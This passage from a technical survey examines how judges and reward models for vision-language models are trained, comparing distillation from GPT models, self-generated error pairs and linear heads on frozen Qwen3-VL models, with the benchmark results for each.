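| NoCaps captions | 0.417 | 0.638 |

On LLaVA-Bench, the student's scores agreed with GPT-4V's as closely as GPT-4V's repeated scores agreed with each other, which left little room for closer imitation. The student fell well short of that level on VisIT-Bench, which has more charts and other images containing text. Lee and colleagues name such images as a weakness of their judge. Its correlations were generally lower on short answers, which they attribute to training data that consisted mostly of long ones. Its correlations were also low for captions, but GPT-4V's own caption scores were unstable,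 which limits what any student can learn from a single score per caption.

On LLaVA-Bench, agreement with people was lower, with a correlation of 0.639 between the student's scores and those of human annotators on 15 items with handwritten rubrics. The student's correlation with GPT-4V was 0.786. The paper's introduction swaps the two figures, which makes the student look closer to people than to its teacher.

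### The data behind LLaVA-Critic

Xiong and colleagues built LLaVA-Critic, also from 2024, as a general judge that could replace GPT models in existing benchmarks. They therefore took the evaluation prompts for its pointwise data from seven benchmarks that already used GPT models as judges. The questions came from eight public instruction collections, and most of the answers came from VLFeedback. GPT-4o wrote reference answers where a prompt required them, then scored the models' answers and justified the scores.

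The team used existing verdicts for the pairwise data. It took 20,000 pairs from VLFeedback in which GPT-4V's average ratings differed by more than 0.6. To teach the student to declare a tie, it took another 5,000 from VLFeedback in which the ratings were identical on all three criteria. The remaining pairs came from two human-labelled collections, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V.

| Source of the verdict | Samples |
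|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores for single answers | 72,782 |
| GPT-4V ratings, clear difference | 20,000 |
| GPT-4V ratings, tie | 5,000 |
| Human choices (LLaVA-RLHF) | 9,400 |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | 5,700 |

People supplied 15,100 of these roughly 112,900 verdicts, or about 13%, and 38% of the verdicts on pairs. LLaVA-Critic is therefore mainly but not entirely a distilled judge.

GPT-4o received the verdict for every pair, including those that people had labelled, and wrote a rationale for it. Its reasons may therefore differ from the annotator's. For example, a person may have preferred an answer for its brevity, while GPT-4o justified the choice with a detail in the picture. In MM-RLHF, by contrast, the annotators wrote their own reasons and GPT-4o expanded them.

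Xiong and colleagues trained the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision for one pass over the whole collection. They also trained a version based on the older LLaVA-NeXT, which has 8 billion parameters.

### Agreement with GPT-4o is not accuracy

To test how well the students imitated GPT-4o, the team compared the students' scores with GPT-4o's on 14,174 answers from seven benchmarks, six of which had also supplied evaluation prompts for the training data. The team also compared the students' judgments with human scores and preferences from MLLM-as-a-Judge, whose prompts were not in the training data. The table shows both comparisons, with accuracy on pairs calculated without ties.

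| Model | Correlation with GPT-4o | Correlation with people | Pairs judged as people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.439 | 73.6% |

Training brought the smaller model closer to both GPT-4o and people. The larger one moved clearly towards GPT-4o's scores, but its accuracy on human preferences rose by only 1.4 points. It probably learned, in part, how GPT-4o uses a scale. Before training, LLaVA-OneVision often repeated the same score, such as 6 on one benchmark, and training spread its scores out.

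Scoring a student judge by its agreement with the teacher counts the teacher's mistakes as correct answers, so the student's accuracy can't be estimated from the agreement rate without knowing the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher is right on 74% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 90%, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on where they disagree. If the student is equally likely to disagree whether the teacher is right or wrong, its accuracy is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 69%.

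The student built on LLaVA-NeXT had a correlation of 0.713 with GPT-4o's scores. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, however, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) list LLaVA-Critic-8B at 41.2% on VL-RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o at 65.8%. They believe ties are one reason why VLMs that write their verdicts score low, at least on the benchmark's general questions.

Measurements of agreement with humans are uncertain. MLLM-as-a-Judge reported a correlation of 0.490 between GPT-4V and people, but Xiong and colleagues got 0.424 when they ran GPT-4V with the same code.

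The human labels in the training data seem to have contributed little to the result on pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 66.4% when Xiong and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's pointwise scores alone, and 68.9% when they added all 40,100 pairs. Those pairs include GPT-4V's verdicts as well as human ones, so the human labels account for at most part of the 2.5-point gain.

### What later judges take from a teacher

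Zang and colleagues used a proprietary model only for its verdicts when they trained IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters. For part of the training data, they started with questions that had known answers and had an open VLM generate alternatives. GPT-4o compared each alternative with the known answer, and those it rated worse became the rejected answers in preference pairs. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer instead of GPT-4o. The team also added existing collections, including LLaVA-Critic and VLFeedback, and removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer. On VL-RewardBench, IXC-2.5-Reward matched GPT-4o's overall score of 65.8% and had a higher average over the three categories of questions (70.0% versus 62.4%).

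Other judges are trained on a teacher's verdicts indirectly, through data sets reused from earlier projects, and the label on such data can hide where the verdicts came from. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 236,000 samples used to train UnifiedReward as human preference data. The image-generation samples do come from human ratings and votes, but all 50,000 image-understanding samples come from LLaVA-Critic, and at most 15,100 of those can have a human verdict. The team kept the written justifications so that the model could learn from human reasoning, although GPT-4o wrote the ones in LLaVA-Critic.

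A teacher model can also be used only at the start of training. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to train UnifiedReward-Think. The team collected 5,000 long rationales from GPT-4o, all about generated images, and trained UnifiedReward on those that led to the labelled verdict, to teach it the format. The model then wrote its own rationales for a much larger set of examples. The team trained it on the rationales that ended in the right verdict, and used reinforcement learning for the examples it had got wrong.

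In this last stage, the model writes eight rationales with verdicts for the same example. Each earns one point for the correct format and one for a verdict that matches the label. The training signal is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight texts have the right format and six reach the right verdict, the mean reward is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The six successes get an advantage of about +0.58 and the two failures about −1.73, so training makes texts like the successes more likely and texts like the failures less likely. The reward does not depend on how closely the wording resembles GPT-4o's.

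The model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench changed as follows:

| Stage | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5% |
| After GPT-4o's rationales | 66.9% |
| After its own successful rationales | 72.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.8% |

Copying the rationales did not by itself improve the verdicts. Reinforcement learning without any rationales reached only 69.0%, so writing an explanation helped when combined with reinforcement learning. GPT models still influenced the outcome through the labels, because the 30,000 image-understanding examples came from LLaVA-Critic and the accuracy reward depended on matching its verdicts.

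The teacher can also be an open model. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes Proxy-GRM, a judge with 7 billion parameters that learned from Qwen3-VL-235B before undergoing reinforcement learning. The student can still inherit the teacher's errors, but because the teacher's weights are public, developers can keep a copy and won't lose access if its owner retires it.

High scores from this group need checking. *R1-Reward* (2025) reports large gains from reinforcement learning, and *Rationale Matters* lists the judge at 71.9% on VL-RewardBench. *DT2IT-MRM* repeated the test and measured 50.8%. It found that the original evaluation had always placed the better answer first, which rewards a judge for favouring that position. R1-Reward also often got stuck repeating itself, which prevented the code from extracting a verdict, so the 50.8% may partly reflect unusable output. In the same tests, UnifiedReward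 dropped from 67.5% to 63.0%, while UnifiedReward-Think stayed almost unchanged at 73.0%.

### Better labels from the same kind of teacher

*DT2IT-MRM*, published in April 2026, criticises how earlier projects obtained their labels. A teacher that can't answer a question has no sound basis for grading other models' answers to it, yet earlier teachers often worked without a known correct answer. They also compared several answers at once, even though an answer's position can influence the verdict. And when the better answers mostly come from stronger models, a student can learn to recognise those models' style instead of checking the content.

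The complaint about missing references fits some of the projects it names better than others. In IXC-2.5-Reward, the known answer was one of the two candidates that GPT-4o compared. In LLaVA-Critic, GPT-4o had reference answers for some prompts, but it had written them itself, so they did little to guard against its own mistakes.

The remedy is still distillation, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The team took questions with reference answers from existing collections on charts, documents, mathematics, safety and other subjects. For each question, it picked one of six models at random to write all the candidate answers, so that good and bad answers would usually come from the same model and differ less in style.

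GPT-5.2 receives the image, the question, the reference and all the candidates. The prompt warns that the reference may contain errors and tells GPT-5.2 to write its own answer first. GPT-5.2 then sets weights for six criteria: accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics, and scores each candidate from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The overall score is the weighted average. If accuracy had a weight of 0.5, helpfulness 0.3 and language quality 0.2, an answer with scores of 10, 8 and 9 would get 9.2.

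Some questions get only good answers or only bad ones, which makes it hard to form useful pairs. When all the candidates score low, a randomly chosen proprietary model writes a better answer using the reference. When all score high, the team adds noise to the image and has the original model answer again, which yields a worse answer in the same style.

To deal with position bias, the team also has GPT-5.2 score every candidate alone, and keeps a pair only if the same answer wins in both the joint and the separate scoring. This filter removed about one pair in six, reducing the collection from 405,000 pairs to 337,000. Training on the filtered pairs raised the student's overall accuracy on three tests combined from 76.9% to 78.7%. Adding the more varied answers had brought a smaller gain, from 76.1% to 76.9%.

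The finished student, based on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, outperformed its teacher. The table includes Multimodal RewardBench, a larger test with 4,711 samples.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| Student, distilled pairs only | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Student, final training data | 83.5% | 79.3% |

The student can beat GPT-5.2 because it learned from labels that were better than GPT-5.2's unaided judgments. When GPT-5.2 labelled the training data, it could consult a reference answer, which it didn't have in the tests, and the filter removed many of its inconsistent verdicts. The student's lead was smaller on the VQA part of Multimodal RewardBench, where it scored 89.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 85.9%.

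The published experiments don't show how much the reference answers contributed, because they don't include a version without them. Students trained on 317,000 of the team's pairs reached an overall accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 72.7% for students trained on the same number of pairs from VLFeedback. But VLFeedback used a much older teacher and answers from older models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the better labelling procedure.

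The final version adds 133,000 pairs derived from human preferences between generated images, so it is not purely distilled either. The team showed the judge both images and the text prompt used to generate them, and trained it to score the correct statement about which image was better above the false one.

The rest of the added data came from five open collections, including VLFeedback and MM-RLHF. Adding them unfiltered to the distilled pairs and the image preferences lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. The team then used several reward models to find doubtful labels and reversed the most suspicious ones. It kept the pairs on which its own judge agreed with the label and had several VLMs vote on the rest, showing them the answers in both orders. Adding the filtered collections instead raised accuracy to 80.5%. Filtering by agreement with the current judge takes little compute,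 but it can remove correct labels that the judge needs to learn from.

### The people behind a distilled verdict

Distillation avoids paying a person for every verdict, but the people who annotated the teacher's training data still influence the result. When GPT-4o rates a careful answer above a fluent but wrong one, its verdict partly reflects what those annotators rewarded. The student learns their preferences indirectly, from the teacher's verdicts, without access to their names, guidelines or individual ratings.

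Researchers add their own priorities through the evaluation prompt. Li, Xie and colleagues chose the three criteria for VLFeedback, and the 15,000 rubrics in Prometheus-Vision grew out of 50 that the team wrote by hand. In *DT2IT-MRM*, GPT-5.2 judges each candidate against a reference answer that the prompt describes as human-generated. Supplying reference answers takes far less human labour than ranking every set of candidates, especially when the reference answers already exist.

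The human judgments used to train the teacher are much harder to examine. Zhang and colleagues could audit Polaris because its ratings are public, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's annotators tended to reward long descriptions, a student model may learn that preference too, and the student's developers have no records to trace it.

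## Judges trained with neither human preferences nor a teacher

Developers can make preference pairs without paying annotators or querying a proprietary model by having a program introduce errors into correct captions. For example, if the program changes "red" to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence", the original is the better caption, so nobody has to compare the two.

Lin and colleagues had one VLM write answers, damage some of them and judge the resulting pairs. Li and colleagues applied simple text edits to human-written captions and trained a judge that adds only a few thousand weights to an existing VLM.

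### A model that makes and judges its own errors

Lin and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open VLM from Meta, and 100,000 questions about images from the training data of LLaVA-OneVision. For captions and other long answers, they had the model write two responses to the same prompt. They kept one unchanged as the better response and told the model to rewrite the other, replacing one or two details but keeping the length, structure and style. Some instructions asked for the change near the beginning, others near the middle or end, so that a judge couldn't succeed by checking only the first sentence.

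The label is correct only if the unchanged response is more accurate. It usually should be, but the model also makes mistakes without being asked to. If the unchanged response miscounts the horses and the altered one gets only the fence wrong, each has one error and the label is arbitrary. The alterations can also be crude. In the skyline example, the model changed at least five details instead of one or two, which makes the wrong description easy to spot.

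Questions with short answers need another method, because changing "A" to "D" often gives a pair that is too easy and doesn't reproduce the faulty reasoning behind a real wrong answer. The team therefore had the model answer each of these questions 16 times. If at least five responses gave the same answer, a response with the most common answer became the better one in the pair, and a randomly chosen response with a different answer became the worse one. For example, if the model counts two horses in nine responses, three in four and one in three, a response with "two" is treated as better than a response with "three" or "one".

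The model then judges each pair in both orders, and the team keeps its explanations only if both verdicts match the intended one. The team trains the model on these explanations and verdicts, then starts the next round with the improved judge.

Over four rounds, the share of the data that passed this filter rose from 19% to 43%. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the model was matching labels it had produced itself. A blind check was more informative, though it covered only 20 examples. Explanations from later rounds were better in 55% of cases, and those from early rounds in 10%. One pair of captions described a red double-decker bus, which the worse caption called blue. After the first round, the judge accepted both colours as accurate and chose the better caption for its detail. After the third, it rejected the worse caption because the colour was wrong.

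### Large gains from a low start

The table shows the judge's accuracy after each round, with larger models for comparison. The VL-RewardBench figures are averages over three categories of questions.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, untrained | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| After round 1 | 45.2% | 51.9% |
| After round 2 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| After round 3 | 48.8% | 53.8% |
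| After round 4 | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 71.3% |

The paper's abstract reports a final VL-RewardBench score of 0.51, which is close to the judge's hallucination score (51.4%) but not to its average. On that benchmark, the 11B judge caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Llama model eight times its size. GPT-4o still scored higher than the judge on both averages.

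On VL-RewardBench, the untrained model scored 38.3%, which is worse than chance, and the trained model scored only slightly above chance. The low initial score suggests that the untrained model gave unusable verdicts or consistently chose the worse answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting such faults rather than from getting more information from the image.

The gains were largest where the training pairs resembled the test. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 51.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs and from 56.5% to 68.9% on the VQA part of Multimodal RewardBench. On safety, it rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%. Lin and colleagues had not asked the model to write harmful or biased responses, so the judge had no such examples to learn from.

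The judge's accuracy in assessing the correctness of captions fell from 58% to 52% on the Multimodal RewardBench pairs taken from NoCaps, a captioning data set. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 64% on VisIT-Bench, which has more varied instructions. The team suspects that NoCaps shows a wider range of objects than the training images. The artificial errors may also have been easier to notice than those in real captions.

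### Why majority votes beat correct answers

Many of the short-answer questions came with a known correct answer. Lin and colleagues also trained a version on pairs in which the better response matched that answer and the worse one didn't. The version that used majority voting beat it by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and 9.5% on the VQA part of Multimodal RewardBench.

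One reason is that more of the majority-vote pairs passed the filter in each round, which gave the judge more training data. When the team cut the majority-vote set to the size of the other set, its advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

The team suggests that the rest of the gap arises because a judge can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. In one example, two responses transcribe a long number from an image, and one adds a digit. The judge picks the right response, but only because that response also describes the font and colour. Training on that explanation teaches the judge to reward detail. But this can also happen with a majority-vote pair, so the example does not explain why voting works better.

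A likelier explanation is that voting selects questions the model answers consistently. Suppose only two of 16 responses are correct and the other 14 give many different answers. The correct answer still yields a pair, but a model that failed 14 times has little basis for explaining why the rare answer is right, and may reach the intended verdict by guessing. Voting drops this question because no answer has five votes. Lin and colleagues similarly note that the correct answers may not match what the model can reliably tell apart.

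Voting produces wrong labels when the responses agree on something false. Five of 16 votes (31%) are enough for an answer to be labeled the better one. The judge then learns to favor the model's common mistakes and mark down correct answers from other models. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) criticizes majority voting in general for mainly reinforcing consistency with what the model already produces.

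*V-Zero* (2026) found a similar advantage outside judging. It trained a VLM to answer questions, using majority votes as the correct answers, and the model outperformed one trained on human-labelled data. The advantage is therefore probably not an accident of one experiment, but neither project shows that majority votes would still work better for a model that is often confidently wrong.

The whole procedure took about 400 hours on H100 graphics processors, which would cost $1,200 at an assumed $3 per processor hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent human annotation would cost $500,000 to $1 million, and distillation from GPT-4 $5,000 to $10,000. However, GPT-4V's ratings for VLFeedback cost only about $330. Independence from the teacher's owner is therefore a stronger argument than cost for choosing self-training over distillation.

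### A linear head on a frozen model

Li and colleagues left the underlying VLM unchanged. They used Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, in sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. As the model reads an image, a prompt and a caption, each of its layers represents every token as a vector. The judge takes the caption's vectors from one intermediate layer, averages them and multiplies the average by a set of trained weights:

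s(x, q, y) = w · (1/|y|) Σ h_t

Here x is the image, q is the prompt, y is the caption, |y| is the number of tokens in y, and h_t is the vector for token t at the chosen layer. Training changes only the linear head, whose weights are w. In the 2B model, the head has 2,048 weights, one for each entry of h_t.

The choice of layer made a large difference. With the 4B model, a head on the best layer reached 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 57.5% for a head on the last layer. The best layer was four below the top in the 2B model, six in the 4B model and twelve in the 8B and 32B models. Other training choices mattered much less. Changing the form of the loss, using four times as many pairs or training for twice as many steps moved the 2B result by at most 1.4 points.

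Li and colleagues took the better captions from PixMo, a collection of long image descriptions, and used a program to make the worse ones from them. In the version with 15,000 pairs, about two thirds of the edits replaced words for colour, number, size or position. The rest attached the ending of another image's caption, reordered and dropped sentences, or replaced the whole caption with one from another image. The program made 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core.

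The team avoided having a model write the worse captions, because human and model text differ in much more than accuracy. To test this risk, they trained a head to prefer human captions over a VLM's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and tended to choose captions with more hallucinations. The head had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both responses. Lin and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because the same model writes both responses in each pair.

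### Comparing every caption in a batch

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but it compares each real caption with all the edited captions in a small batch:

L = (1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ −log σ(β(sᵢ⁺ − sⱼ⁻))

B is the number of pairs in the batch, sᵢ⁺ is the score of real caption i and sⱼ⁻ is the score of edited caption j, each calculated with that caption's own image. Li and colleagues set B to 8, which gives 64 comparisons. The factor β is 0.1, so a gap of 10 points has the same effect as a gap of 1 point in the ordinary loss.

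In a batch of two pairs, the first contains the red-fence and blue-fence captions, which score 20 and 10. The second, for a photograph of a black cat, contains "a black cat on a sofa" and "a white cat on a sofa", which score 15 and 0. The red-fence caption leads the two edited captions, blue fence and white cat, by 10 and 20 points, and the black-cat caption leads them by 5 and 15. The four losses are about 0.31, 0.13, 0.47 and 0.20, and average 0.28. Training pushes most to widen the smallest gap, the 5 points between the black-cat and blue-fence captions.

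Comparing different photographs also puts their scores on a common scale, which the ordinary loss does not do. In theory, this determines the scores except for one constant shared by all images.

### What the head is really measuring

Li and colleagues worked out which score would minimise most of this loss if the judge could assign any score to any text. The answer is a density ratio:

s*(x, q, y) = (1/β) log [p(y | x, q) / q̄(y | x, q)] + C

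The numerator is the probability that the text appears as a real caption of this image, the denominator is the probability that the editing process produces it, and C is a constant. The ideal score therefore measures how much more likely the text is as a real caption of the image than as a product of editing.

Suppose that, for the photograph with the red fence, the red-fence caption is 20 times more likely to be real than edited, and the blue-fence caption is 20 times more likely to be edited than real. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Dividing this by 0.1 puts the red-fence caption about 30 points above C and the blue-fence caption about 30 points below it.

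When the red-fence and blue-fence captions are compared in training, the red-fence caption is the real one 400 times as often as the blue-fence caption. The loss is smallest when σ(β × gap) equals the red-fence caption's share, 400/401, which requires a gap of about 60 points. The formula is exact only for comparisons between different entries in the batch, which make up seven eighths of the total, and a linear head can only approximate it.

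The choice of edits matters because, under this formula, a judge could succeed by recognising the topic if all the worse captions came from other photographs. Training would not teach it to separate the two fence captions, since both mention horses. Li and colleagues trained a model this way. It reached 99% accuracy on its own task but scored below the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench.

Some of the original captions can be wrong. In a simplified version of the problem, if 90% of the originals are correct and each edit switches between a correct and an incorrect version, the label is wrong in 10% of pairs. The correct version still scores higher, by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, because most of the labels are right.

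The formula also has no term for how serious an error is. A real model can write a badly wrong caption that looks nothing like a caption with one swapped colour word, and the head may score it highly.

### Comparison with GPT-4o

The table compares the head on the 32B model with GPT-4o. The category scores for GPT-4o are the ones that Lin and colleagues list.

| Test | 32B linear head | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
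| VL-RewardBench, all pairs | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| General questions (181 pairs) | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| Hallucination (749 pairs) | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Reasoning (317 pairs) | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Average of the three categories | 64.9% | 62.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3% | 72.8% |

The 6.6-point lead on VL-RewardBench comes entirely from the hallucination category, which contains 60% of the pairs. GPT-4o was better in the other two categories, and the head did slightly worse than guessing on general questions. These results fit its training, which covered detecting false details but not what makes a true answer useful. If each category counts equally, the lead falls to 2.5 points. The difference on Multimodal RewardBench is too small to show which judge is better.

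GPT-4o is also an old yardstick. By the same category average, *MSRL* lists GPT-5-mini at 70.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 73.4%.

Much of the head's performance comes from the base model. Without any training as a judge, Qwen3-VL-2B reaches a category average of 55.0% by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two responses. This is above the 53.8% that the older 11B Llama model reached after four rounds of self-training. The linear head also fails to use some of the base model's ability. On MMRB2, a newer benchmark that includes generated images, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.6% when it wrote out its judgments, while the head scored 59.9%. The head needs much less computation because it generates no text.

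The safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench mainly measured how the heads' scores varied with response length. The 2B head gave longer responses lower scores and got 99.8% on the category, while the 8B head gave them higher scores and got 18.7%, although both had trained on the same kind of edits. About a third of the edits changed the caption's length, and the loss does not force the head to ignore length. Li and colleagues therefore compare heads on five categories, leaving out VQA as well as safety and bias.

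### Perturbations against another automatic source

To find out how useful the edits are for training, Li and colleagues compared them with preference pairs from *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which also involve no human preferences. A VLM writes several responses to the same prompt. A language model then splits each response into single claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the fence blue?" for a caption that mentions a blue fence. An open VLM answers the questions, and the response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one.

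Splitting the responses makes the task easier for a weak labeller. When Yu and colleagues checked the pairs made this way, people agreed with 96.7% of them, compared with 66.7% when the VLM evaluated whole responses.

All the judges in the next table use the 2B model and 15,000 training pairs. RLAIF-V's training data overlaps with 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs, so the last column leaves those out.

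| Training pairs | Trained part | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | Head | 57.4% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Mixed edits | Head | 58.4% | 67.9% | – |
| RLAIF-V | Head | 54.4% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Whole language model | 61.3% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

When only the head was trained, the judge learned more from edited captions than from the same number of RLAIF-V pairs. However, the edited captions are longer, with 6.1 to 6.4 million tokens in total compared with 2.6 million for RLAIF-V, which may explain part of the advantage.

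Training more of the model on RLAIF-V closed most of the gap and gave the best result on Multimodal RewardBench. Edited captions therefore seem to suit a tiny head especially well, which can pick up a simple and consistent difference but not a subtle one. The experiment is no evidence that edited captions would beat human preferences, because people didn't label the RLAIF-V pairs.

### Equal scores, different judges

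Two heads can learn different things from the same pool of edits and still tie on a benchmark. Li and colleagues used CLIP, the image-text model behind CLIPScore, to measure how much each edit lowered the similarity between caption and image. They trained one 2B head on edits that lowered it a lot and another on edits that barely changed it. In many of the latter pairs, the changed word came after the first 77 tokens, the most CLIP can process.

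The two heads scored almost the same on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%, but differed more on VL-RewardBench. The second head scored 6.4 points higher on hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%), while the first scored higher on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

### Choosing the best of 16 captions

In Best-of-N selection, a judge chooses among outputs from one model, which usually resemble each other more than the responses in a benchmark pair do. Li and colleagues sampled 16 captions per image from Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters and measured hallucinations in the captions their judges chose.

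For the measurement, they used CHAIR, a metric that Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced. It looks for mentions of 80 types of object and checks them against human object labels and human-written captions from COCO, a large photo collection. It has two versions:

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR_i = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

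In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a model's caption describes a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR_i is 0.33, and CHAIR_s is 1 because the caption contains at least one such object. CHAIR ignores colours, and fences are not among its 80 object types, so it would count no errors in the blue-fence caption.

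When choosing among 16 real captions, the heads trained on edited captions picked ones that contained hallucinations about as often as the model's default caption, which it writes by taking the most probable next token each time. In a separate test, the same heads ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. Both results fit the density ratio, which would suggest that these heads can detect a planted error but can't tell which real caption is the most truthful.

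The team then changed only the training pairs. It took outputs the Qwen models had actually produced and labeled them right or wrong automatically, using CHAIR for captions and known answers for questions. This gave 3,462 pairs, each with a correct and a wrong output for the same prompt. The table shows CHAIR_s for the captions each method chose. The two prompt sets contain 500 prompts each.

| Prompt set and caption model | Default caption | 8B head, edited captions | 2B head, verified errors | Best possible choice |
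|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, 2B | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| Set 1, 8B | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Set 2, 2B | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Set 2, 8B | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The head trained on verified errors lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 5.1 points compared with the default caption. Its training pairs came from the same pools of captions as the test, so a second version, trained without any pairs from the second prompt set, provides cleaner evidence. It still lowered the rate on that set by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.9).

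A perfect choice would have lowered the rate by about 30 points, so the head achieved only a sixth of the possible reduction. CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the test results. The gain shows that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects, but Li and colleagues note that it does not show that they are more accurate in general or still as informative.

The head that chose better captions scored lower on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the 2B head trained on edited captions and 68.2% for the 8B one. About 70% of its training pairs concerned correct and incorrect answers to questions, and the benchmark's pairs often test other things. A developer who chose the judge with the highest benchmark score would have ended up with worse captions.

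Question answering gave similar reason for caution. On 500 hard questions that Claude had written about COCO images, the most common of 16 answers from the 8B model was correct 66.8% of the time. Choosing with the 2B head raised this to 77.6%, and choosing with the 8B head to 74.0%, although the 8B head had the higher VL-RewardBench score. But taking the answer to which the untrained 2B model gave the highest probability scored 76.0%, which was not statistically different from the 2B head's result. On two established tests, MathVista and MMMU, taking the most common answer beat the 8B head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A trained judge is thus most useful when the answering model repeats the same mistake, and even then it may not need training on preferences.

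The team also used the 8B head to select pairs for training the 2B captioning model. Training on these pairs reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 44.6% to 39.0%. Training on random pairs reduced it to 41.2%, so selecting pairs with the head accounted for only 2.2 percentage points of the drop.

### Learning from text preferences first

*MSRL* still uses human preference labels but reduces the number of multimodal ones, since preferences between text-only answers are much more plentiful. Its judge, built on the open VLM InternVL3.5-8B, learns in three stages.

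In the first, it trains on 40,000 text examples with explanations from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-annotated collection. It then trains with reinforcement learning on another 400,000 text preferences. The parts of the model that process images stay fixed.

In the second stage, the judge receives about 19,000 multimodal preference examples with a written caption in place of each image or video. It also learns to write both the caption and a judgment from the original image. The third stage uses reinforcement learning on about 20,000 examples with the actual images and videos.

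The resulting judge averaged 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a judge trained on the same multimodal data without the other stages. The average fell to 68.8% without the text stage and to 72.6% without the final stage. The judge trained without the final stage still depends on multimodal preferences, because the second-stage examples keep their original labels when captions replace the images.

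Training on text preferences helped most on questions where seeing the image mattered least. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4% on general questions, but only from 74.5% to 78.2% on hallucination. The linear head showed roughly the opposite pattern. Text can teach a judge to prefer a relevant, well-argued answer to a rambling one, but it can't teach the judge to see that a fence is red. Edited captions can help with the colour of the fence, but they provide little information about which true answer a reader would prefer. The two methods could complement each other, though none of these projects combined them.

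*MSRL* also relies on a proprietary model. GPT-5 wrote the captions for the second stage, and the judge learned to reproduce them. GPT-5 supplied no verdicts, but the details in its captions influenced which parts of an image the judge learned to describe.

### The human work that remains

The linear head needs no human preferences, but it needs good human captions. Li and colleagues describe PixMo's captions as coming from the web, although only the images do. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) report paying people to describe each image aloud for at least 60 seconds, and later for at least 90. People gave more detail in speech than in writing, and the recordings showed that they had not copied a VLM's description. A text-only language model then turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words.

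Li and colleagues used 70,000 of these captions. At one minute each, that is at least 1,170 hours of speech, close to the 1,280 hours estimated earlier for MM-RLHF's long-answer image questions. The 15,000 pairs that were enough for the 32B head represent about 250 hours. The captions already existed for another purpose, so the judge's developers paid nothing for them. A team working with medical scans or technical drawings might have to commission its own.

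The head that reduced hallucinations depended on human work in another way, since CHAIR can identify an absent object only because people had labelled the objects in COCO's photographs. Images without such labels would need a different check.

Both projects also start from models that had learned from people. Meta used human preferences to tune its Llama 3 models, so Lin and colleagues' model already reflected some of what annotators valued before the first round. The Qwen3-VL models are also instruction-tuned.

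Proprietary models may also have influenced the training data. Lin and colleagues took their questions from LLaVA-OneVision's training data, which Deitke and colleagues classify as distilled because it includes material from proprietary VLMs. They also gave their model sample captions in the styles of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to make its writing more varied. PixMo was built without VLMs, but Deitke and colleagues acknowledge using closed text-only language models for several of its data sets.

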